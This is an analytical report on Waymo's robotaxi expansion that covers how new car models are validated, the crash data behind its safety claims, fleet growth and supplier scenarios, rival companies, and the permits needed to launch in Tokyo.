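
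| Starting speed | Braking distance at 8 m/s² | Braking distance at 7 m/s² | Speed of the weaker-braking car where the other has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7.8 m | 8.9 m | 9 mph |
| 40 mph | 20.0 m | 22.8 m | 14 mph |
| 65 mph | 52.8 m | 60.3 m | 23 mph |

At 40 mph, the two cars' stopping distances differ by less than 3 meters, but the second car would hit a pedestrian standing where the first one stopped at 14 mph. If Waymo used the first car's braking figures for the second, the software would follow other traffic too closely and sometimes brake too late. Waymo can avoid this by measuring the second car and leaving a larger margin.

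Delays matter as well. An electric car slows partly by using its motor as a generator and partly with ordinary brakes, and the carmaker's software divides the braking between them. If a new model's brakes took a tenth of a second longer to respond, the car would travel another 1.8 meters at 40 mph before slowing.

Steering differs for similar reasons. The front and rear axles are 2.99 meters apart on the I-PACE and 2.85 meters apart on the bZ4X. With the front wheels at the same angle, the Toyota would turn about 5 percent more tightly at low speed, so the same steering command would take it along a different path.

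Waymo also has to know what the car can do after a fault. Automotive Dive mentions backup steering and braking when describing the sixth generation, but each carmaker builds these systems differently. A backup brake may be weaker than the main one, or a backup steering motor may be slower. Engineers have to disable the main systems at different speeds and on different surfaces, and confirm that the car can still stop safely.

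### Testing before the driver leaves

Waymo tests new hardware on closed courses, in simulation and on public roads. In simulation, it can repeat dangerous situations that are rare or would be unethical to stage, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway.

Waymo prefers closed-loop simulation, in which the other vehicles react to what the Driver does. The simplest kind of simulation replays a recording, so if the Driver brakes earlier than the original car did, the surrounding traffic carries on as before and the result soon stops being realistic.

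The accuracy of a closed-loop test depends on its model of the car. If the simulated bZ4X stops a little too quickly, it will end up slightly out of position, and the other vehicles will react to the error. Waymo's recordings also come mostly from I-PACEs, so the company has to work out what the bZ4X's sensors, which are mounted in different places, would have detected.

Waymo uses another AI system, which it calls the Critic, to look for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving in simulation and on the road. This should help when Waymo adds a new car model, because the same braking command could feel smooth in one car and abrupt in another.

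On public roads, a specialist sits behind the wheel until Waymo is ready to let the car drive alone. Employees usually ride first, then the public. The Ioniq 5 uses sensors already in service on the Ojai, so its rollout should show how long it takes to switch cars when the sensors stay the same. If it reaches driverless rides in less than the 19 months the Ojai took, that would be encouraging for the bZ4X.

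### The safety case for a new model

According to its safety page, Waymo aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk" when deciding whether a vehicle is ready. It breaks the possible hazards into categories, sets acceptance criteria and checks the evidence against them before release. It repeats this evaluation for every new combination of software and hardware.

The evaluation covers the vehicle's design, its driving and the way Waymo operates it. Applied to the bZ4X, this suggests roughly the following:

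| Area | Evidence a bZ4X would need | How much could come from earlier cars |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle design | Sensors cover the surroundings, and the car stops safely after a fault | Little |
| Driving | The car avoids collisions and follows local traffic law | Much, after new tests with the bZ4X's sensors and brakes |
| Operation | Staff can inspect, charge, repair and remotely assist the cars | Most, where Waymo already runs a service |

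Waymo tests how well the Driver avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the danger. This is a harder standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Driver into them in simulation. The Driver avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver involved. A car with a longer stopping distance could do worse in the same test, so good results with one car don't guarantee good results with another.

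The main weakness is that Waymo writes its own criteria and decides whether it has met them. Waymo has published the criteria and describes the safety case as an independent analysis of that process. But an outsider would need the bZ4X's test results to judge whether that car was ready.

### Where "up to 20x safer" comes from

Dolgov's claim in Toyota's release links to the same safety page and is based on very few crashes. Over the 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with the about 58 that Waymo would expect from human drivers.

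The counts for each city follow from Waymo's published rates and mileage:

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | About 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | About 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | About 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | About 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | About 2 | 0 |

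Waymo's advantage is real, but its size is very uncertain. One more serious crash would lower the "20x" figure to about 15, and one fewer would raise it to 29. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for three serious crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo could be anywhere from about 7 to about 90 times safer. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.

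The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It doesn't adjust for serious human crashes that were never reported to the police, which probably makes its own record look slightly worse by comparison. But it leaves a crash out of the serious category when it can't get the police report in time, so the count of three could rise.

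An outside study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. Results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

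### Would a bZ4X be as safe?

Waymo pools the miles from all its hardware, but the I-PACE must account for at least 95 percent of them. Waymo had driven 7.1 million driverless miles by October 2023, months after it retired the Pacifica. Quartz (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. With about 100 Ojais among several thousand cars, the vans probably drove no more than 2 million of those.

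Waymo defends pooling crash data from its different vehicles by arguing that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare. It also says researchers often group different manufacturers' cars when they study a safety technology. For new hardware, Waymo relies on the safety case.

The crash data give some support to the idea that the driving system matters more than the car. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was at intersections, where it had 15 when 404 were expected. Avoiding those crashes depends heavily on noticing other traffic and giving way, skills that should carry over to a Toyota. The I-PACE's modern safety equipment doesn't explain the results, since a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars.

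Rear-end crashes are more likely to depend on the car model. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 183, and the reduction from the human benchmark was only 48 percent. In the years the IIHS studied, Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other drivers hit them from behind only 40 percent less often. A car that brakes more sharply gives the driver behind less time to react, so Waymo will have to make the bZ4X's braking safe for the people behind it as well as those in front.

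The roads will differ, too. Analysts cited by Quartz objected that the results cover only city roads that Waymo had already mapped. Traffic drives on the right in all five cities, and they get almost no snow.

Even if the bZ4X drove as well as the I-PACE, "20x" might not apply abroad, because the ratio also depends on how well local people drive. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. But its rate is 71 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 90 percent lower in San Francisco, because human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many such crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Japan and Britain have lower road death rates than the United States, so Waymo could perform equally well there and still have a smaller advantage over human drivers.

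The bZ4X will need a long time to establish its own record for serious crashes. Human drivers have 0.21 of these per million miles in the American benchmark, so the bZ4X would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer. That would take 100 cars about two to three years if each drove as much as Waymo's American cars do. Crashes with any injury are about 18 times as common, so they could give a useful first result within a year if Waymo publishes the bZ4X's mileage separately.

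## Does buying from several carmakers let the fleet grow faster?

Buying from several carmakers probably won't let the fleet grow faster before 2028. Nearly every car Waymo can add in 2026 is an Ojai from a single supplier, and the Ioniq 5 and the bZ4X still have to finish testing. Having several suppliers protects Waymo if it loses one of them. But more cars may not soon bring many more rides, because Waymo's cars in California now drive almost half their miles without a passenger.

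### The reported target

The news outlet Semafor first reported the plan on October 19, 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles and meant to "amass" 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Semafor cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Waymo has not announced either target and did not immediately respond to Reuters.

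Other counts from this fall put the fleet at about the same size, far below 8,000. On September 1, Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026) put it at just over 4,000 vehicles. On October 20, Herger estimated 4,000 to 4,500.

Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to about 4,000 in September 2026, or by roughly 160 a month. Adding 4,000 more between October 19 and the end of 2026 would take about 380 a week, or about 1,650 a month, more than ten times that rate. Growing from 8,000 to 20,000 during 2027 would take 1,000 a month, more than six times the earlier rate.

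Waymo has about 3,500 I-PACEs and plans to have imported 5,100 Ojais by the end of December, for a total of 8,600. A fleet of 8,000 would be almost every vehicle it owns, excluding wrecks and test cars. Waymo may well reach 8,000 if Semafor's sources were counting vehicles owned, but if they meant cars that carry passengers, it would have to put thousands of Ojais into service within weeks.

Waymo has enough money for the cars. Claims Journal reports that Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October from lenders including PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street, after raising $16 billion from shareholders earlier in the year at a $126 billion valuation. At about $111,000 for a finished Ojai, 16,000 more vehicles would cost around $1.8 billion, just over a third of the loan.

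The loan may be expensive, though. Before the deal closed, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the debt would have no credit rating and could cost more than 5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. On $5 billion, a 5-point premium would add $250 million a year in interest. That is almost $10 a ride at 500,000 rides a week, but it would be about $2 at 2.5 million.

Octus, a credit news service, had earlier reported that Waymo planned to borrow only $2 billion to $3 billion. One of its sources said even that would be among the largest financings ever for a company with negative EBITDA, meaning one that loses money before interest, taxes and depreciation. Waymo therefore has a strong reason to start earning fares from new cars soon after it pays for them.

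### How many rides the cars would provide

Waymo provides roughly 500,000 paid rides a week, according to EVwire, an electric-car news site. With 4,000 cars, that is about 18 rides per car per day, down from about 24 in May 2025. All of these figures are rounded, but the fall of a quarter is probably too large to be due to rounding. The fleet count also includes cars that are charging or under repair.

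Waymo's cars in California are busier than that average. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxi companies may charge for rides. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) lists at least 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and 900 in Los Angeles at the start of that month, plus dozens in San Diego. Waymo's California cars therefore averaged about 24 rides each per day.

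That would leave about 143,000 rides a week for the 1,700 or so cars in other states, or 12 per car per day. This estimate is uncertain. Waymo's national total was already about 500,000 in August, when California had fewer rides, so the September total was probably higher. Still, new cities tend to start with few regular customers, and Waymo will send many of its additional cars to them.

The table below gives weekly rides for each fleet size at all three rates.

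| Fleet | At 12 rides per car per day | At about 18 | At 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 336,000 | 500,000 | 672,000 |
| 8,000 | 672,000 | 1 million | 1.34 million |
| 20,000 | 1.68 million | 2.5 million | 3.36 million |

Waymo could provide its current 500,000 weekly rides with only about 3,000 cars if each still made 24 trips a day. Keeping its cars busier would add as much capacity as buying hundreds more.

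Some estimates of Waymo's traffic are much higher than half a million rides a week, or about 2.2 million a month. Herger suggested around 4 million a month, based on 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. But 1.4 million matches the monthly average for all of California in the second quarter, so he probably mistook a statewide figure for a regional one.

### A supply scenario for the end of 2027

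The scenario below illustrates where 20,000 cars could come from. It generously assumes that 3,400 I-PACEs are still running, that Waymo equips every vehicle it receives before the year ends, and that the Tokyo fleet reaches its planned 100 cars, all bZ4Xs. In the first case, Waymo keeps importing about 370 Ojais a month, its pace in 2026. In the second, a new law stops the imports at the end of December 2026. The Ioniq 5 has to make up the difference.

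| Vehicle platform | Ojai imports continue | Ojai imports stop |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar I-PACE | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Ojai | 9,500 | 5,100 |
| Toyota bZ4X | 100 | 100 |
| Total without Hyundai | 13,000 | 8,600 |
| Ioniq 5s needed to reach 20,000 | 7,000 | 11,400 |
| Ioniq 5s needed per month in 2027 | About 580 | 950 |

The growth reported for 2026 depends almost entirely on the Ojai. InsideEVs reported in January that about 1,000 I-PACEs were still to come, and Waymo planned to finish equipping them this year. Hyundai's first cars for passenger service are due only this month. If imports continue, the Ojai would also supply about 56 percent of the 16,000 vehicles Waymo would add between October 2026 and the end of 2027. The Ioniq 5 would supply about 44 percent and the bZ4X less than 1 percent.

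Hyundai could probably build 7,000 cars in a year, since its Georgia factory has far more capacity than that. Getting them approved in time is harder. If the Ioniq 5 takes as long as the Ojai did, it will open to all riders only around December 2027. Waymo could then end the year with thousands of Ioniq 5s in Arizona that are not yet carrying the public.

About 13,000 is therefore a more believable upper limit for cars in public service by then. Waymo could exceed it by approving the Ioniq 5 sooner or buying more vans. To reach 20,000 without Hyundai, it would have to import 950 Ojais a month in 2027, more than two and a half times the current rate, and pay about $550 million in duty on them.

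The bZ4X can add very little to Waymo's fleet in 2027, because Waymo will still be testing it and will need only a small fleet in Tokyo. Even if Toyota offered thousands that year, Waymo would have no approved service to use them in.

### The Mesa plant and Toyota's factory

Every Ojai and Ioniq 5 in the scenario has to go through the Mesa plant, so a delay there could hold up vehicles from both suppliers. Waymo expects the plant to handle tens of thousands of vehicles a year at full capacity, which would be more than enough for 1,000 a month. But in 2025 Waymo had not yet installed the plant's automated assembly line.

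Waymo doesn't publish the plant's output, but it can be roughly estimated from the fleet's growth and the finished vans still parked at the plant. The fleet gained about 2,500 cars between May 2025 and September 2026. In August, an enthusiast counted 953 Ojais at the plant, of which 684 seemed ready, according to EVwire. Adding those 684 to the fleet's growth gives about 3,200 vehicles in 16 months, or 200 a month. The plant's recent output is probably above that average, since Waymo said in October that it was increasing Ojai production.

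The same observer reported an Ioniq 5 that seemed ready, the first at the site. An outsider can see whether a car has its sensors but can't tell whether Waymo has finished checking it, so the car may not have been ready.

The number of cars the building can handle depends on how long each one spends there, which Waymo hasn't published either. The number in the plant at any moment equals the number finished per day multiplied by the days each one spends inside, so halving that time would raise output as much as building a second plant. Suppose Mesa completes 48 cars every working day, or about 12,000 a year. If each spends five days inside, the plant holds 240 at a time. At 40 square meters per car, including room to work, they take up 9,600 square meters, less than half of the floor. If each spends ten days inside, they fill nearly 90 percent of it, leaving hardly any space for parts.

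The vehicles arrive in Mesa at different stages of completion. The I-PACE arrives finished, so workers have to open it up to install the wiring. Zeekr ships the Ojai as a stripped shell, which should save some of that work. Hyundai prepares the Ioniq 5 for automated driving at its own factory, but the companies have not said how much of Waymo's wiring the car will already have.

Toyota could reduce this work the most. If it fits the sensors and computer where it builds the bZ4X, its workers can lay the cables before they install the seats, carpets and roof lining. They can also find faulty connections while the panels are still off.

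Building the car and installing Waymo's equipment in the same factory could slow the assembly line. A busy line finishes a car about once a minute. If the equipment took an extra two hours to install, a robotaxi that stopped on the line for it would delay more than 100 ordinary cars. Toyota would have to divide the work into many short steps or do it in a separate part of the building. "Under one roof" could mean either, and the gain would be smaller with a separate area.

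Waymo's Mesa plant is more flexible than a line at Takaoka, which can make only Toyotas. Waymo designed Mesa to handle several models, so if Ojai imports stopped, the same people and much of the same equipment could work on Ioniq 5s. Waymo can also change a sensor bracket or a cable there at any time, while Toyota would want to approve the change, retrain its workers and order the new part well in advance. Factory installation suits a large run of identical cars, and Waymo is not publicly known to have ordered one from Toyota yet.

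### Several suppliers or one

Waymo's best reason for buying from several carmakers is that any one of them could stop supplying it, as Jaguar did when it stopped building the I-PACE. Congress could now cut off the supply of Ojais. If Waymo had no other supplier and imports stopped at the end of December, it would be left with about 8,500 vehicles, and fewer as crashes took them out of service.

A second model protects Waymo only if it is ready before the first becomes unavailable. If Congress acted now, the Ioniq 5 would be ready some months too late, but Waymo would at least have begun testing it. Without a second model under way, Waymo would need to choose a carmaker, adapt a car and validate it. It took Waymo well over four years to get from its announcement with Zeekr to the first public rides in an Ojai.

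The other suppliers could also help Waymo use vans it could no longer bring to America. Axios suggested that Waymo could send future Zeekr production to robotaxi markets overseas and rely on the Ioniq 5 in the United States. Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026) describes the Zeekr-built Ojai as a logical candidate for Europe, where engineers developed it, though Waymo has confirmed no such plan. Sending vans overseas would let Waymo keep spreading the Ojai's engineering costs over more vehicles after losing its largest market for the van.

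Bargaining power is a weaker argument for now. Waymo can threaten to move its orders only when it has another approved car to buy, and the Ojai is currently the only model in service that is still in production. Once the Ioniq 5 joins it, Waymo could ask Hyundai and Zeekr to compete on price. But splitting its orders makes Waymo a smaller customer for both companies, so each has less reason to keep a model in production for it.

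A clearer gain is that Waymo can get cars built in both the United States and Japan, which no single factory could provide. Waymo avoids import duty on an Ioniq 5 built in Georgia, and a bZ4X built in Toyota City is already in Japan.

The main cost of buying several models is engineering. Waymo has to adapt and validate each model, whether it buys 100 cars or 10,000, and it doesn't publish what this costs. If it came to $200 million per model, for example, engineering would add $10,000 to the cost of each car in a fleet of 20,000 of the same model, or $40,000 if the fleet were split evenly among four models. Using the same generation of the Driver in more than one model lowers this cost and lets Waymo order the same cameras and lidars for all of them.

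Running several models also adds smaller burdens that add up, such as a larger reserve of spare parts. Suppose a depot uses an average of 16 front bumpers a month, and that crashes happen at random. The monthly number will typically vary by about 4, the square root of 16, so a careful manager might keep 8 extra bumpers. If the depot runs four models in equal numbers, it uses 4 bumpers a month of each, with a typical variation of 2. An equally careful manager would keep 4 extra bumpers per model, or 16 in all, which doubles the reserve for the same number of crashes. Mechanics also have to learn four sets of repairs, and police and firefighters have to know how to open and disable four different cars.

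Waymo cited simpler support when it retired the Pacifica. It can now limit the difficulty of supporting several models by using one model in each city. When it began public service in three cities on September 1, it sent only Ojais to Denver and San Diego and only I-PACEs to Tampa, according to Axios. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix already have both models, but their fleets are large enough for Waymo to keep spare parts for each.

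Having two suppliers for the United States looks worth the added cost, because Waymo could easily lose the Ojai. The case for a third model there is much weaker, since it would require another round of testing and make the supply only a little more secure. The bZ4X makes more sense in countries where neither of the other two cars is an obvious fit.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Cruise Origin

Some of Waymo's rivals avoid relying on other carmakers by building their own vehicles. Tesla has gone furthest. It makes well over a million cars a year and uses its own models as robotaxis, so it can enlarge its fleet without another carmaker's agreement. Yet Tesla started autonomous rides only in 2025, and Stumpf wrote in October 2026 that it wasn't close to Waymo's scale. Tesla has far more cars than it can run without drivers, which is strong evidence that a large supply of vehicles isn't enough to produce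 a large robotaxi service.

Amazon's Zoox builds a boxy robotaxi with no steering wheel and seats that face each other. Its factory in Hayward, California, has a 21-station assembly line. According to Value the Markets' *Amazon hopes to deliver 10,000 robotaxis annually with new factory, challenging Waymo*, which is based on reporting from 2025, Zoox was then making one robotaxi a day and hoped to reach three an hour in 2026 and 10,000 a year by 2027. At three an hour, building 10,000 vehicles would take more than 3,300 hours, or about 13 hours every working day for a year.

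Zoox controls its vehicle's entire design, so it doesn't have to remove a driver's seat or work around another company's brakes, but it must pay for a factory that makes nothing else. When Waymo needs fewer cars, Hyundai can sell its Ioniq 5s to private buyers, but Zoox has no such customers. Zoox's vehicle also has no steering wheel or pedals, so it needed an exemption from American safety standards written for cars with drivers before it could carry the public.

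General Motors tried to do the same on a larger scale. In 2020 its robotaxi company, Cruise, presented the Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals that GM planned to build in Detroit. GM stopped the project in July 2024, citing uncertainty over whether regulators would accept the design, and said Cruise would use the next Chevrolet Bolt instead because each car would cost much less. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, about 14 months after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

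The Origin failed for several reasons, and having only one supplier was not the main one. But GM both owned the robotaxi business and built its cars, so one decision by its management ended both. No carmaker can shut down Waymo this way. Waymo has also kept the steering wheel and pedals in every model it uses for passengers, so it hasn't had to wait for the kind of regulatory exemption the Origin needed.

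| Company | Who builds the vehicles | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Several carmakers | Can replace a lost supplier | Repeats engineering and testing for each model |
| Tesla | Tesla | Very large supply of cars | Its driverless service is far smaller than its car production |
| Zoox | Zoox | Complete control of the design | A costly factory with one product |
| Cruise (closed) | GM | Owner with factories and money | Depended on one company's decisions |

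### Are cars the limit at all?

A shortage of cars limited Waymo at the start of 2026, as S&P Global found, but by August it was less clear whether it still did. Waymo had hundreds of apparently finished Ojais parked in Mesa, and its customers were taking fewer rides in California than in the spring.

Permits explain part of the delay. Newmobility.news reports that Waymo could not charge for Ojai rides in California until August 14, when the state's Public Utilities Commission gave its approval, so finishing vans faster in Mesa would not have brought in California fares any sooner. The outlet says more than 300 Ojais were carrying early-access riders by early August. It dates Waymo's figure of just over 100 to May, so the lower number that other reports gave in August was probably out of date. Even with 300 in use, more than twice as many vans were at the plant and appeared ready.

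Hubbard's figures for the third quarter suggest that California had more cars than its passengers needed for at least part of the summer:

| California | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from the second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million | Down 3% |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million | Up 18% |
| Share of miles without a rider | 47.9% | Up from 41.1% |
| Average trip with a rider | 4.25 miles | Up from 3.93 miles |

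Waymo drove about 5.1 million more miles than in the previous quarter, and about 4.4 million of those extra miles were driven without a passenger. Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a car has to reach its next customer and return to the depot to charge. But miles driven without an assigned ride rose by 50 percent in three months.

If the share of empty miles had been the same as in the second quarter, the fleet would have driven 13 percent more miles with passengers without driving more in total. For a California fleet of about 2,100 cars, that is like adding 270.

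Hubbard offers three possible causes, which could all be true: the fleet grew faster than demand, Waymo was sending cars into areas where it planned to open, or it was still recovering from a pause in freeway driving. The first would be the most worrying for a company that plans to have five times as many cars. It is less alarming given that demand recovered in September, when rides rose to a record 357,000 a week from an average of about 288,000 in July and August. But September was only about 8 percent above the previous weekly peak in April.

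The freeway pause may account for much of the weak summer. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and began to return to them at the end of July. Airport trips take longer on city streets, so a robotaxi can complete fewer of them in a day, and some passengers will choose a faster car. Waymo suspended freeway rides again in November, so the fourth quarter could look similar, and buying from more carmakers would not prevent that.

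A larger fleet also needs places to charge, clean and repair the cars, as Stumpf points out. Judging by California's figures, each car drives about 170 miles a day. At 0.45 kWh a mile, including power for its computer, it would need about 77 kWh a day. A charger delivering 100 kilowatts would supply that in about 46 minutes, or about an hour including the time to swap cars, so it could serve 16 cars in a 16-hour day. On these assumptions, 16,000 more cars would need about 1,000 more fast chargers, in cities where land is expensive and a large new electrical connection can take years.

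The need for remote assistance also grows with the fleet. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars in California stopped for help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, whether or not they had passengers. At 170 miles per car per day, 4,000 cars would stop for help about 3,300 times a day, and 20,000 cars would stop nearly 17,000 times. Waymo would have to hire and train many more people or improve the Driver so that it handles more of these situations without help.

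New territory could still absorb a lot of cars. Within a week in October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service area in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). If the area grows but the number of cars doesn't, each car has to drive farther to its next passenger, so waiting times get longer and empty miles increase.

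Waymo spreads its cars very unevenly. The fleet sizes and areas below are Herger's minimum figures for September 1, so the densities are approximate.

| Region | Cars | Square miles | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 7.5 |
| San Francisco area | 1,200 | 330 | 3.6 |
| Austin | 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 1.4 |
| Houston | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| All regions | 3,800 | 1,590 | 2.4 |

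At the average density, the 250 square miles added in October would need about 600 cars, fewer than the number of Ojais that already looked ready in Mesa in August.

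## What does a Toyota built in Japan offer Waymo in Japan?

Waymo plans a fleet of only about 100 cars in Tokyo, and it could launch service there without any Toyotas. Its local partners and the I-PACEs it has been testing since 2025 matter more for the launch than the bZ4X does. The bZ4X should help mainly afterward, because Toyota still makes it and can supply parts locally.

### Waymo's record in Tokyo

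Tokyo was the first city outside the United States where Waymo put its cars on public roads. Waymo's *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024) announced the plan that December. Nihon Kotsu, the city's largest taxi company, would manage and service the cars. GO, which Nihon Kotsu partly owns, runs a leading taxi app.

Leussink (2025), in *Waymo to begin data collection in Tokyo with driver-operated test rides*, reported that Waymo would start collecting data that April with 25 human-driven I-PACEs. Nihon Kotsu had set up a depot for the cars and sent drivers to Phoenix for training. The drivers mapped parts of seven central wards: Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chuo, Shinagawa and Koto. Waymo gave no date for a service then, saying only that it would love to have a business in Tokyo in the longer term.

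Waymo says that by March 2026 the software was driving the cars, with a Nihon Kotsu driver in the driver's seat to supervise. The cars were still at this stage in September, when the three companies agreed to prepare for a commercial launch in 2027. News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* confirms that the test cars had drivers on board. Waymo has not announced any trips in Tokyo with the driver's seat empty, even without passengers.

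Toyota has no announced role in this testing. Autofile's *Robotaxi testing in Tokyo* (2026) describes Waymo's work there as a collaboration with Toyota, but Waymo names only Nihon Kotsu and GO as partners. Waymo's cars reached Tokyo before its first agreement with Toyota became public.

*Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (青山, 2026) describes how the companies will divide the work once the service opens. GO will design the service and deal with the taxi operators. Nihon Kotsu will handle daily operations, the depots and customer support, and Waymo will supply the Driver and the fleet management systems. In America, Waymo often does most of this itself. It will presumably have to share the fares in Tokyo, but the companies have not published their terms.

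Passengers will be able to call a car through GO's app or Waymo's, and GO's will also offer ordinary taxis. That suits a small fleet, because a GO customer can take a taxi when all the nearby Waymos are busy instead of waiting 20 minutes or giving up on the app. Fares are to stay at their present level, according to *自動運転タクシーが2027年いよいよ東京を走る｢Waymo｣日本交通､GOが描く商用化への道* (石井, 2026).

### Driving on the left, in narrow streets

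Cars in Japan drive on the left, so the difficult turn across oncoming traffic is the right turn, and passengers get in and out at the left curb. Waymo could partly prepare its software for this by mirroring recordings of American streets in simulation, but the simulated streets would still have American signs and drivers.

Many of the rules differ too. The Japanese stop sign is a red triangle that points down. Americans can usually turn right on a red light, but drivers in Japan may not make the equivalent left turn. A green arrow lit beneath the red permits movement in the direction it shows. Cars must generally stop before a railroad crossing even when the barrier is up. On September 1, 2026, Japan cut the default speed limit on narrow local roads from 60 to 30 kilometers an hour (19 mph), so a car whose software still used the old limit would now be speeding.

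Local driving habits are harder to program than traffic rules. Japanese drivers often flash their hazard lights to thank someone who has let them in, while in America the same signal usually means a car has stopped or has a problem. When two cars meet on a street with room for only one, local drivers have a sense of who should back up. Professional taxi drivers are useful at the wheel during the mapping stage because the recordings show how they handle such moments.

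Many of Tokyo's side streets are about 4 meters (13 feet) wide or less. The table shows how much space would remain if two identical cars met on one. The car widths exclude mirrors and Waymo's sensors.

| Car | Width | Space left in a 4-meter street |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota JPN Taxi, a common Tokyo cab | 1.70 m | 0.61 m |
| Toyota bZ4X | 1.86 m | 0.28 m |
| Jaguar I-PACE | 1.90 m | 0.21 m |
| Zeekr Mix, the Ojai's close relative | 2.00 m | 0.01 m |

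Two bZ4Xs could hardly pass each other on these streets, counting mirrors, so the Toyota is only slightly better than the Jaguar. It has a clearer advantage over the Ojai, which would be awkward there if it is as wide as the Mix. Waymo says its cars already navigate narrow neighborhood roads in Tokyo under supervision, but it has not said how often the driver has to step in.

The I-PACEs' maps and recordings will be useful to the bZ4X. Engineers can test the Driver in a simulation of central Tokyo based on the maps (Waymo, 2025), and the recordings show how local cyclists, pedestrians and drivers behave.

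The 25 cars would collect little local data by Waymo's standards. If each covered 100 kilometers a day on 300 days a year, together they would drive 750,000 kilometers (about 470,000 miles) annually. That is less than 0.2 percent of the driverless distance used to calculate Waymo's American safety figures. That much driving should be enough to reveal unfamiliar signs and common habits, but far too little to measure how often serious crashes happen. To estimate that rate, Waymo will have to rely mostly on simulation and its American record.

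### The permits

Japan has allowed Level 4 driving on public roads since April 1, 2023, when changes to its Road Traffic Act took effect. To run cars without drivers, a company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees the police. The company must describe where and when the cars will run and appoint a supervisor to monitor them and respond to accidents. The supervisor may work from a control room.

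The commission also considers whether the service would benefit local residents, and it consults the mayors of the places involved. Each Tokyo ward has its own mayor, so a service covering all seven test wards could involve seven mayors. A taxi that may turn down almost any street also requires a much larger application than a shuttle bus that follows one road, because the application has to describe the route.

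The transport ministry has to approve the car itself under a different law, the Road Transport Vehicle Act. The ministry examines the automated driving system as part of the vehicle and sets the conditions for using it, such as the kinds of road, the top speed and the weather. An approval for the I-PACE would not automatically cover the bZ4X.

Japan also requires a taxi license to carry paying passengers, with some exceptions, mainly in rural areas. Even under the ride-hailing scheme that Japan introduced in April 2024, private drivers who use their own cars at busy times work under a taxi company's management. Nihon Kotsu already has a license and nearly a century of experience with the rules, so Waymo doesn't have to start its own taxi company.

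| Requirement | Who decides | Waymo's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver at the wheel | No Level 4 permit needed | Under way |
| Approval of the car and its driving system | Transport ministry | None announced |
| Permit to run without a driver | Tokyo's public safety commission | None announced |
| Taxi license | Transport ministry | Nihon Kotsu has one |

In September Waymo said it and its partners were working with government ministries to get the permits and licenses they needed. The companies haven't said which of the three will apply for the driverless permit, or for which car.

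Japanese law requires a safety driver, as Autofile reported, but only for companies without a Level 4 permit. This is why the test cars all have a safety driver. The first permit went to a service of small electric carts in Eiheiji, a town in central Japan, in May 2023. Most of the services approved since then have been shuttles and buses on fixed routes. News On Japan describes the Tokyo plan as Japan's first commercial driverless *taxi* service, which is safer than 石井's broader claim that it is the country's first commercial use of Level 4.

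A launch in 2027 depends partly on how long the reviews take. In 2024 the Japanese government set out to cut the approval process from about 11 months to two. An application made in December 2026 would succeed around February 2027 if the process took two months, and around November if it took 11. Either would allow a launch in 2027, but an 11-month process would leave almost no time to deal with problems.

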